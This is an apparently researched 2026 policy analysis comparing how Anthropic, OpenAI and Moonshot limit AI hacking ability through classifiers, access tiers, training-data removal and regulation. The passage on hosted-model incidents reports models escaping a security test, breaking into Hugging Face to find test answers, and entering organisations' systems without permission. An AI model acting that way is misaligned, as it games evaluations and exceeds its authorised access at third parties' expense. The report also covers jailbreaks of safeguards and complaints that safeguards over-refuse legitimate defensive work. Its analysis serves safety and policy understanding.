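Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, since an attack may be split into small steps that each look harmless. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. It logs every time an employee looks at the data and doesn't use it for training. Users still give up some confidentiality, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside evaluators withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because of the policy. Monitoring also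 requires the developer to have access to the records and people to review them. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automatic warnings, so most of its customers can't join the verification program there.

As a last layer, the developer can withdraw a user's access. This can stop someone whom every other layer missed, though the developer may notice the misuse only after the damage is done. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access to its verification program at any time and at its own discretion, so an honest user whose work looks suspicious can lose a tool they depend on. Withdrawal works only if nobody else has a copy of the model.

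### Anthropic's access levels

When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead. The classifiers consistently flagged requests in all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 scored nearly the same as Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the same model achieved arbitrary code execution in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, the browser test on which K3 never achieved it.

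Anthropic blocks the kinds of work that help attackers more than defenders. It lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, the form in which users receive software. Attackers more often have to work from compiled programs. The library's programmer could ask Fable 5.1 to find the missing length check in the label program and add it. The classifiers should block a request to search only the compiled program for flaws, or to write an exploit for it.

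Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This safety margin, as Anthropic calls it, was much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic has since made the safeguards less restrictive. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company expected that model's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

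Security professionals whose work the classifiers block can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Since October it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum number of users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
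| Red Team Access | Authorized attempts to break into systems, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Some activities remain forbidden at every tier, including extortion, destroying data on a large scale and causing physical damage. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

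Organizations with Defense Access must also protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the codes that let their software use the model) at least every seven days. An attacker who stole one of these keys would get a model with fewer safeguards without passing an identity check. Stricter rules apply from 15 December.

### OpenAI's threshold and the Daybreak tiers

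OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous hacking ability, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a specialist version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, are High but not Critical.

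Reaching the threshold can delay a model's release. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. By late October, OpenAI had released it to the public as GPT-6 Astra, with cyber safeguards.

Daybreak, OpenAI's program for defenders, has had two tiers since 10 August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the external guardrails that screen requests. OpenAI recommends this tier to most defenders for work such as finding flaws, reviewing code and checking repairs. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

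OpenAI tested how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together or getting around a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer guardrails raised the figure by only half a point, so GPT-5.6 Sol itself must have refused nearly all of the unanswered requests. Blue presumably helps with more routine defensive work, which this test doesn't cover.

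The differences in skill are much smaller. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, the large public exploit test, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI thinks is partly because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writes shorter reports. The specialist training therefore changed which requests the model would carry out far more than it changed the model's skill. The model that OpenAI's ordinary customers use already had much of the ability that OpenAI reserves for Daybreak Red.

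This ability is very useful to defenders. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could have combined, and reported them to Google. It also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater privileges.

For both tiers, OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors their use and requires them to make legal declarations. Individuals have needed hardware security keys since 1 September. OpenAI also encourages customers to let an automatic reviewer check the model's riskier actions before the model carries them out. The reviewer can help even when the user is honest, because a model with fewer safeguards may do something destructive by mistake.

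### Reducing the skill in training

At least one Western lab has also tried to limit hacking through training. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training, ITPro reported. Anthropic was trying to make the model worse at hacking while keeping its other skills. In that statement, it didn't describe its method or say whether it worked. Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* that Opus 4.7 was less advanced at hacking than Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was the more capable model overall, so the difference isn't evidence that the efforts succeeded. Moonshot disclosed more, naming the kinds of data it removed and publishing scores with and without the removals.

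Anthropic's approach to its next two Opus models was closer to Moonshot's. The company "intentionally avoided" training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks, much as Moonshot dropped security tasks from reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that Opus 5 still became substantially better at hacking because it was more capable in general, and Moonshot observed the same about K3.1 Pro.

However, Opus 5 improved unevenly. Anthropic's September system card compares it with Mythos 5 on two tests. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw in open-source software and take the first steps towards exploiting it, from about 830 starting points. The Firefox test consists of 250 attempts to produce a working exploit from known crashes.

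| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: reached the top score | 4 times | 13 times |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: working exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% |

The two models were almost equally good at finding flaws and getting partial control of the browser, but Opus 5 was far behind at turning that partial control into a working exploit.

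Leaving out cyber training may be the reason. In ordinary programming, Opus 5 was close to Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. It came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a coding test. But this is not a controlled comparison, because Opus 5 costs half as much to use and the two models probably differ in many other ways. Fable 5's safeguards may also have lowered its scores on some programming tests by handing tasks to Opus 4.8.

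If the explanation is right, it supports the argument that removals like Moonshot's can favor defenders, since Opus 5 still finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5.

Besides leaving out this training, Anthropic gave Opus 5 classifiers that block requests to write exploits, test whether an attacker could break into a system, or search compiled programs for flaws. But in October, in an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic called Opus 5.5 "our most capable cyber model yet". OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically to be better at cybersecurity work.

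### The approaches side by side

| | Moonshot: downloaded K3.1 Pro | Anthropic: Fable and Mythos | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data removal | Cyber material removed from mid-training and reinforcement learning | Tried reducing the skill in Opus 4.7; no cyber tasks in training for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Extra cyber training for GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Refusals | Yes, but none in AISI's network tests | Mythos 5.1 refuses 88.5% of harmful cyber requests | Strong in GPT-5.6 Sol, deliberately weak in GPT-5.6-Cyber |
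| Classifiers | None, unless the owner adds them | On requests and answers, with fallback to a weaker model | Automatic screening of requests, removed for Daybreak Blue |
| Identity checks | None | For the Cyber Verification Program | For Daybreak |
| Monitoring | None by Moonshot | All traffic on the strongest models kept for 30 days | Monitoring of Daybreak users |
| Withdrawal | Impossible | Possible at any time | Possible, because OpenAI hosts the models |
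| Published evidence of effect | 81.0% instead of 90.5% on its own exploit test | On cyber tests, Fable 5.1 performs like Opus 4.8 | 1.5% of advanced requests completed, against 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber |

The scores in the last row come from different tests, so they don't show which approach reduces hacking more. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures also describe users who ask openly, and someone trying to defeat the safeguards may do better.

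Anthropic can measure the effect of its safeguards more easily than Moonshot could, because it only has to switch them off, while Moonshot had to train a second version of an enormous model. Anthropic can also easily measure the side effects. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that the cyber safeguards made Fable 5.1 score 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of ordinary command-line work. Moonshot hasn't published a comparable figure for its removals.

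### Three users

Suppose a hospital's security team wants to check an old program. With Fable 5.1 or later, the team can look for flaws in the source code and repair them without special approval. If the team has to confirm that a flaw is real, it can apply for Defense Access, which should take about two days. To write full exploits, it needs Red Team Access, which requires evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted report of an earlier test. High demand has made these reviews take longer than the planned two weeks. OpenAI would probably direct the team to Daybreak Blue first, and to Daybreak Red for exploits.

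Once approved, the team can use models newer than Mythos 5, which K3.1 Pro matched on the institute's networks. The team needs no approval to use K3.1 Pro, but the removals affect the team as much as they affect an attacker.

An anonymous customer gets much less help with hacking from the Western labs. If they ask Fable for an exploit, its classifiers should send the request to Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol would nearly always refuse such a request. The developer can also spot repeated attempts and close the account, although that achieves less if the customer can easily open another.

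The same customer could use K3.1 Pro through an API. Moonshot and outside companies that host the model can add classifiers and monitoring to their own services, but the UK institute got no refusals when it used K3.1 Pro through an API. K3.1 Pro is therefore probably the more useful hacking tool for someone who won't register, even though the labs' best models are more capable.

Users can't download and run Fable, Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol, because their developers haven't published the weights. When someone runs K3.1 Pro from downloaded weights, only the model's refusals and its lack of hacking training limit its use for hacking, and fine-tuning can change both.

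### Objections and the labs' replies

Many security professionals complain that the safeguards get in the way of defense. Axios reported in August that defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. According to Fortune (2026), some users found that Fable 5's strict guardrails made it less useful for coding and security work. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief Asia said even terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a published flaw, often sent a question to Opus 4.8.

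The practitioner contrasted this with a false-positive rate of about 5% that they attributed to Anthropic. Anthropic actually reported that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of all Fable 5 sessions, a figure that includes correct interventions. The overall rate could be low even if the rate for defenders were very high. If 5% of sessions concerned security and the safeguards intervened in 4% of all sessions, nearly all of them about security, they would be intervening in about 80% of security sessions.

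Anthropic acknowledges that many users find the safeguards too broad, but argues that they greatly reduce the chance of misuse. It accepted more false alarms so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone sooner. In June it added a classifier that increased the number of harmless requests flagged during routine coding. It later responded to the complaint mainly by blocking less and expanding its access programs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and the addition of Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.

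Another objection is that defenders come to depend on a company and on the government that regulates it. The suspension in June lasted 19 days for ordinary users, who had done nothing wrong. When reviewing applications, Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an organization works and whether someone could force it to share its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. A capable security team can therefore fail to qualify because of its location or clients. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant can do for cybersecurity more broadly, which may favor large organizations over small ones.

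Anthropic responded to the suspension by calling for clear, lasting rules that apply equally to all developers. It also plans to let some organizations keep their records in cloud storage they control. These steps would make access more predictable and more private, but Anthropic could still withdraw it. Moonshot's argument for open weights is strongest here, because nobody can take K3.1 Pro away from a hospital that has its own copy.

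The most serious safety objection is that the model keeps its full hacking ability. An attacker would get Mythos if all of Fable's safeguards failed or if someone stole the weights.

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Their report led to the US government's order in June. Anthropic replied that much weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. In about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in more than 99% of cases.

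Anthropic says it probably can't make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can notice and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks, and didn't find one. The UK institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would be based on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it.

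A lab could reduce the damage from such a failure by also leaving out exploit training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5. But verified defenders would then get the weaker model too. Access controls, by contrast, let a lab give a skill to only some users, as long as the weights stay on its servers.

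## What the curb achieves once the weights are public

On 4 November 2026, Moonshot gave up most of the controls that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on. AsiaOne notes that a developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once its model's files have spread widely.

### What Moonshot can no longer correct

Updates matter because developers often discover weaknesses only after a release. When researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks and applied it to all users. Moonshot could publish a corrected K3.1 Pro, but nobody would have to switch to it. Users of ordinary software usually want repairs, but someone who uses a model to break into networks has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

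A developer that keeps its model on its own servers also learns from flagged requests what attackers are attempting, and can adjust its classifiers. Moonshot can do this only for customers of its own service.

An open-weight developer therefore has to find out how dangerous a model is before publishing it. The UK and US institutes finished their assessment of K3 in time, but AISI's results for K3.1 Pro came too late to affect the release.

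Moonshot AI intended the removals to leave a limit in the weights that is harder to undo than a refusal, because someone would have to teach the model the missing skill.

Teaching a model such a skill may be getting easier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further. The score on ExploitBench, the public browser test, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai's developers couldn't build enough practice tasks themselves, so the company had AI agents build some of the tasks and some of the automatic checks. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so in principle another company with enough chips and skilled engineers could have done the same, and it could now start from K3.1 Pro.

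### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what other available tools already allow. Moonshot can argue that the removals lowered this risk by leaving attackers with a weaker model. But attackers can use other models, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit test.

Without the removals, an attacker who picks the best open model would get one that scores 90.5% instead of 85.7%.

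K3.1 Pro's lower score doesn't prove that it adds no risk, because an attacker could use it together with DeepSeek's model. If the test has 21 tasks, DeepSeek's model failed three and K3.1 Pro failed four. K3.1 Pro adds nothing on this test if it failed the same three tasks and one more, but if it solved those three, the two models together can solve all 21.

The argument that releasing K3.1 Pro added little risk is weaker for network attacks. The model was the first open one to perform as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, so its release added to what attackers could download.

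The marginal risk of each release can also be small while the total grows large. Suppose each new open model solves four more exploit tasks out of 100 than the last one. Every developer can truthfully say its own release adds little, but after ten releases attackers can solve 40 more tasks. Moonshot's second principle, to gradually raise the cyber ability available in open weights, allows this kind of growth.

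### How much time the removals buy

A curb that only delays an ability could still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix their software. AISI describes the lag between hosted and open models as advance notice of when an ability will become available without a hosted developer's protections. In July, it estimated the lag at four to seven months.

Measured by Moonshot's own pace of progress, the removals set K3.1 Pro back a little over two weeks. The lag allows a second rough estimate. K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both available in July, and their scores on Moonshot's test are 66.7 points apart. If hosted models took four to seven months to make that much progress, the 9.5 points K3.1 Pro lost to the removals represent 17 to 30 days of progress, and the 4.8 points by which the unfiltered version beat DeepSeek's model represent only 9 to 15.

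These figures are very uncertain. Moonshot's test was so small that the delay could be anything from zero to more than three months. The estimates may also be too high, because GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score could hide further progress by hosted models.

Whether a few weeks help depends on the software. In October 2026, two serious flaws became public in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. They let an attacker take control of a server without a password. According to Huxiu's *PHP爆雷引发全球紧急“拔网线”，别指望AI 拯救互联网* (2026), a post on a public forum revealed their existence on 20 October, two days before the planned announcement. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. Dutch and Finnish authorities took some of their online services offline, and several large Japanese sites closed for emergency maintenance.

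Well-maintained software can thus get a fix within a day or so, though installing it everywhere takes longer. Older versions of PHP got no fix, so a few extra weeks would help their users only if they switched to a newer version. The neglected programs that Moonshot hopes open models will protect are often in the same position.

Even large companies can have trouble keeping up. Wu (2026), in *新闻分析｜AI对网络安全的“双刃剑”效应日益凸显*, reports that one of Apple's system updates contained about five times as many security fixes as earlier ones, partly because AI tools had helped find the flaws. Apple also limited how many reports researchers could submit, because AI tools were producing so many false ones. An Italian startup used AI to find more than 50 flaws in Apple's laptop operating system in three weeks, but the limit kept it from submitting them.

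At that rate, a delay of 17 to 30 days would give the startup time to find another 40 to 70 flaws. Apple would gain more from the same time to check and repair flaws already found. The delay is therefore most useful to organizations with a backlog and enough staff to work through it. They also benefit from the lag of several months that existed without the removals, which lengthen it only slightly.

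### How other developers released their models

In August, Z.ai instead published GLM-5.3's hacking scores but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety testing with selected security partners. Anyone could download the weights by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

Z.ai had deliberately added training tasks that rewarded the model for finding flaws. It had not intended the model's exploit score to more than double, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which gives these results from Z.ai's own testing:

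| Model | CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 was at least as good as the best hosted models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. That combination is fairly good for defenders, and it came from a model whose developer had added security training instead of removing it.

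Z.ai's two-week delay was about as long as the low estimate of how long Moonshot's removals would delay attackers, and it didn't make the model worse. It also let security partners use the model before attackers could. But the model's full hacking ability became public when the two weeks ended, whereas anyone who wants to restore what Moonshot left out has to do some work. A developer could combine the two methods. Moonshot released the weights 12 days after its announcement, though it hasn't described any testing by outside security partners during that time.

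The evidence on hacking with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash comes from tests by Moonshot, BB Arena and Tsarimi. Outsiders can usually run such tests only after a model's release, while its developer can run them early enough to change the decision to publish. OpenAI ran a worst-case test of gpt-oss before releasing it, but Moonshot has published no such test of K3.1 Pro.

### Whether other companies will follow

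Moonshot's example could matter more than the 9.5 points if other developers copied it. K3.1 Pro was still a very strong programming model, which makes it harder for competitors to argue that removing attack material would ruin their own products.

But the example depends on Moonshot's own unpublished test, and the company can drop its release rule at any time. A competitor that keeps security material in its training may score higher on exploit tests and attract users who want that ability, including legitimate security teams. If the removals lose a company customers and the benefits go to everyone else, voluntary restraint is unlikely to spread far.

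Moonshot also has its own reasons to look careful. In July, the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, as Constantin reports, and the Chinese government was considering export controls. The removals may still have been sincere, but a company that acts under such pressure may stop once the pressure ends.

Other companies could copy the disclosure more easily. A developer that already filters its data could publish the same comparison on a larger test and have an outside institute check the results before the weights are public. This would be useful even if the filtering turned out to barely work, because other developers could then spend their effort elsewhere.

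### A ceiling that rises with hosted models

Moonshot's rule against extending the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" keeps it from being the first to reach a new level of skill, but doesn't limit how much skill eventually becomes public. Mythos 5 came out in June as a hosted model that only approved users could use. Moonshot kept to its rule, yet by November anyone with enough computing power could download a model about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking AISI's networks.

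Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten AISI's hardest range, the network with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra was publicly available by late October. If open models stay four to seven months behind, an open model that can break into such a network should appear between late February and late May 2027. Moonshot's rule would allow the company to publish such a model.

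The rule also doesn't account for the safeguards on hosted models. Because of them, an anonymous customer probably gets less help from a hosted model than from K3.1 Pro. To keep attackers from gaining anything from its model, a developer would have to compare it with the help that unapproved users can get from hosted models with safeguards in place.

So far, the rule has been easy to meet, since even the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have passed on Moonshot's test. The rule would become important if open models caught up, which may already have happened in finding flaws. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored less than a point higher than Mythos 5, too small a gap to be sure of a real difference. Under a strict reading of Moonshot's rule, though, Z.ai could not have published GLM-5.3, because it was the best at a skill that defenders particularly need. On ExploitBench, which is closer to what attackers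 do, GLM-5.3 was far enough behind that Z.ai could have published it under the rule.

A developer could instead set a fixed limit, such as never publishing a model that can break into a well-protected network with no known weakness. Progress at OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't raise this limit. However, users of open models would fall further behind over time, and the limit would do little for safety once a competitor had published a model that exceeded it. It also wouldn't account for any improvement in how well people defend their networks.

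The limit could also depend on defenders' progress, which affects how much damage an attacker can do. Before publishing a model, a developer could use it to search widely used open-source software for flaws, report them, and wait until maintainers had repaired most of the serious ones. This would be slow and expensive, and the backlog at Apple suggests that maintainers would need help repairing the flaws as well as reports of them.

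### The case for publishing anyway

AISI, which doesn't sell models, says open weights let users run a model privately and adapt it to particular tasks, and help researchers collaborate and study AI safety. A hospital's security team can use such a model privately, and nobody can withdraw it.

The companies that warn most prominently about open models also compete with them, so they have a commercial interest in restricting them. In a post on 17 August that linked to the launch page for GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". At its highest reasoning setting, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on an independent index of general ability and cost $0.68 per task, compared with 63 and $2.34 for Claude Opus 5.

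Hosted models have also caused serious incidents. Wu writes that OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped a security test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and data, to look for the test's answers. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 records of its own security tests and found that its models had entered the live systems of three organizations without permission.

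A warning that serves a company's interests can still be correct. The incidents show that developers need to contain their own models better, but OpenAI could tighten its test environments afterwards, and nobody can do that for every copy of an open model.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which is enthusiastic about open models, suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat warrants. Its evidence is that K3 failed to complete any browser exploit in July, but K3.1 Pro is much more capable. Open models' benefits to defenders are a stronger argument for them than their assumed weakness.

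The release helps both attackers and defenders, but there are no good figures for how much each side gains. Large organizations that can run K3.1 Pro and fix the vulnerabilities it finds probably benefit most. A small organization with old software and no security staff faces the same attackers but can do much less with the model.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government's concern about hacking predates K3.1 Pro. On 7 July, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI models, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute. FDD sees a conflict between China's strategy of spreading open models worldwide and its concern about what the more advanced ones can do.

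China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued the draft on 16 October as *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies China bans or restricts from export. The public could comment until 15 November.

Two of the AI entries, the ban on malware-generating technology and the restriction on vulnerability discovery, directly concern hacking. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the ministry's concern that attackers could use the malware technology against critical infrastructure, the defense industry and government systems.

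The draft export restrictions would probably cover K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that they would apply to models with more than 2 trillion. But companies that publish a restricted AI technology as open source would automatically get a license. According to Xie and Huang, the ministry expects this to let them export almost as soon as they file. Technology that is already public, such as K3, would be exempt.

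If officials decided that a general model counted as technology for generating malicious code, they would ban its export. Moonshot can use the removals to argue that K3.1 Pro is a programming model and not a tool for making malware. That may benefit Moonshot even if the removals made little difference to attackers. The same argument gives other Chinese developers a reason to filter their data.

A model's size is a poor guide to its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with about 32% for the much larger K3. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, well below the draft's 2 trillion threshold, so Z.ai could export the more capable hacking model without a license unless another entry on the list applied.

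Companies immediately had to start registering before they export any of the listed technologies, including by licensing them for use abroad, and this applies until the final list is in force. They have to state the recipient, country and purpose. The requirement also covers exports already under way on 16 October. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, so it presumably had to register.

The Chinese authorities appear to treat a public download as an export, even though it has no single recipient. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The account also said that the restrictions would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. Companies that register tell the government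 what they plan to publish, but MOFCOM's announcement doesn't mention a test of hacking ability.

### The EU's duties for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever their developers are based. Publishing a model for download can count as offering it. The Act excuses open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

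The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. K3.1 Pro is very likely over that threshold. With about 104 billion active weights and six operations per weight for each token, it would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot pretrained the much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and it trained K3.1 Pro a great deal more after K3.

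If so, Moonshot has to notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks on its safeguards), assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists cyberattacks among the risks to assess. The removals could count towards reducing that risk, but Moonshot would need better evidence than an exploit test with perhaps 21 tasks.

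The Act would thus cover a release like this one, but it doesn't require approval before publication or set a maximum level of hacking ability. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot could obey such an order by taking down its download page, but copies people already have would keep working.

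Someone who restores the missing skill would probably not take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original. For K3.1 Pro, that would be at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the model is over the threshold. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens of security text would take less than 1/17,000 of that.
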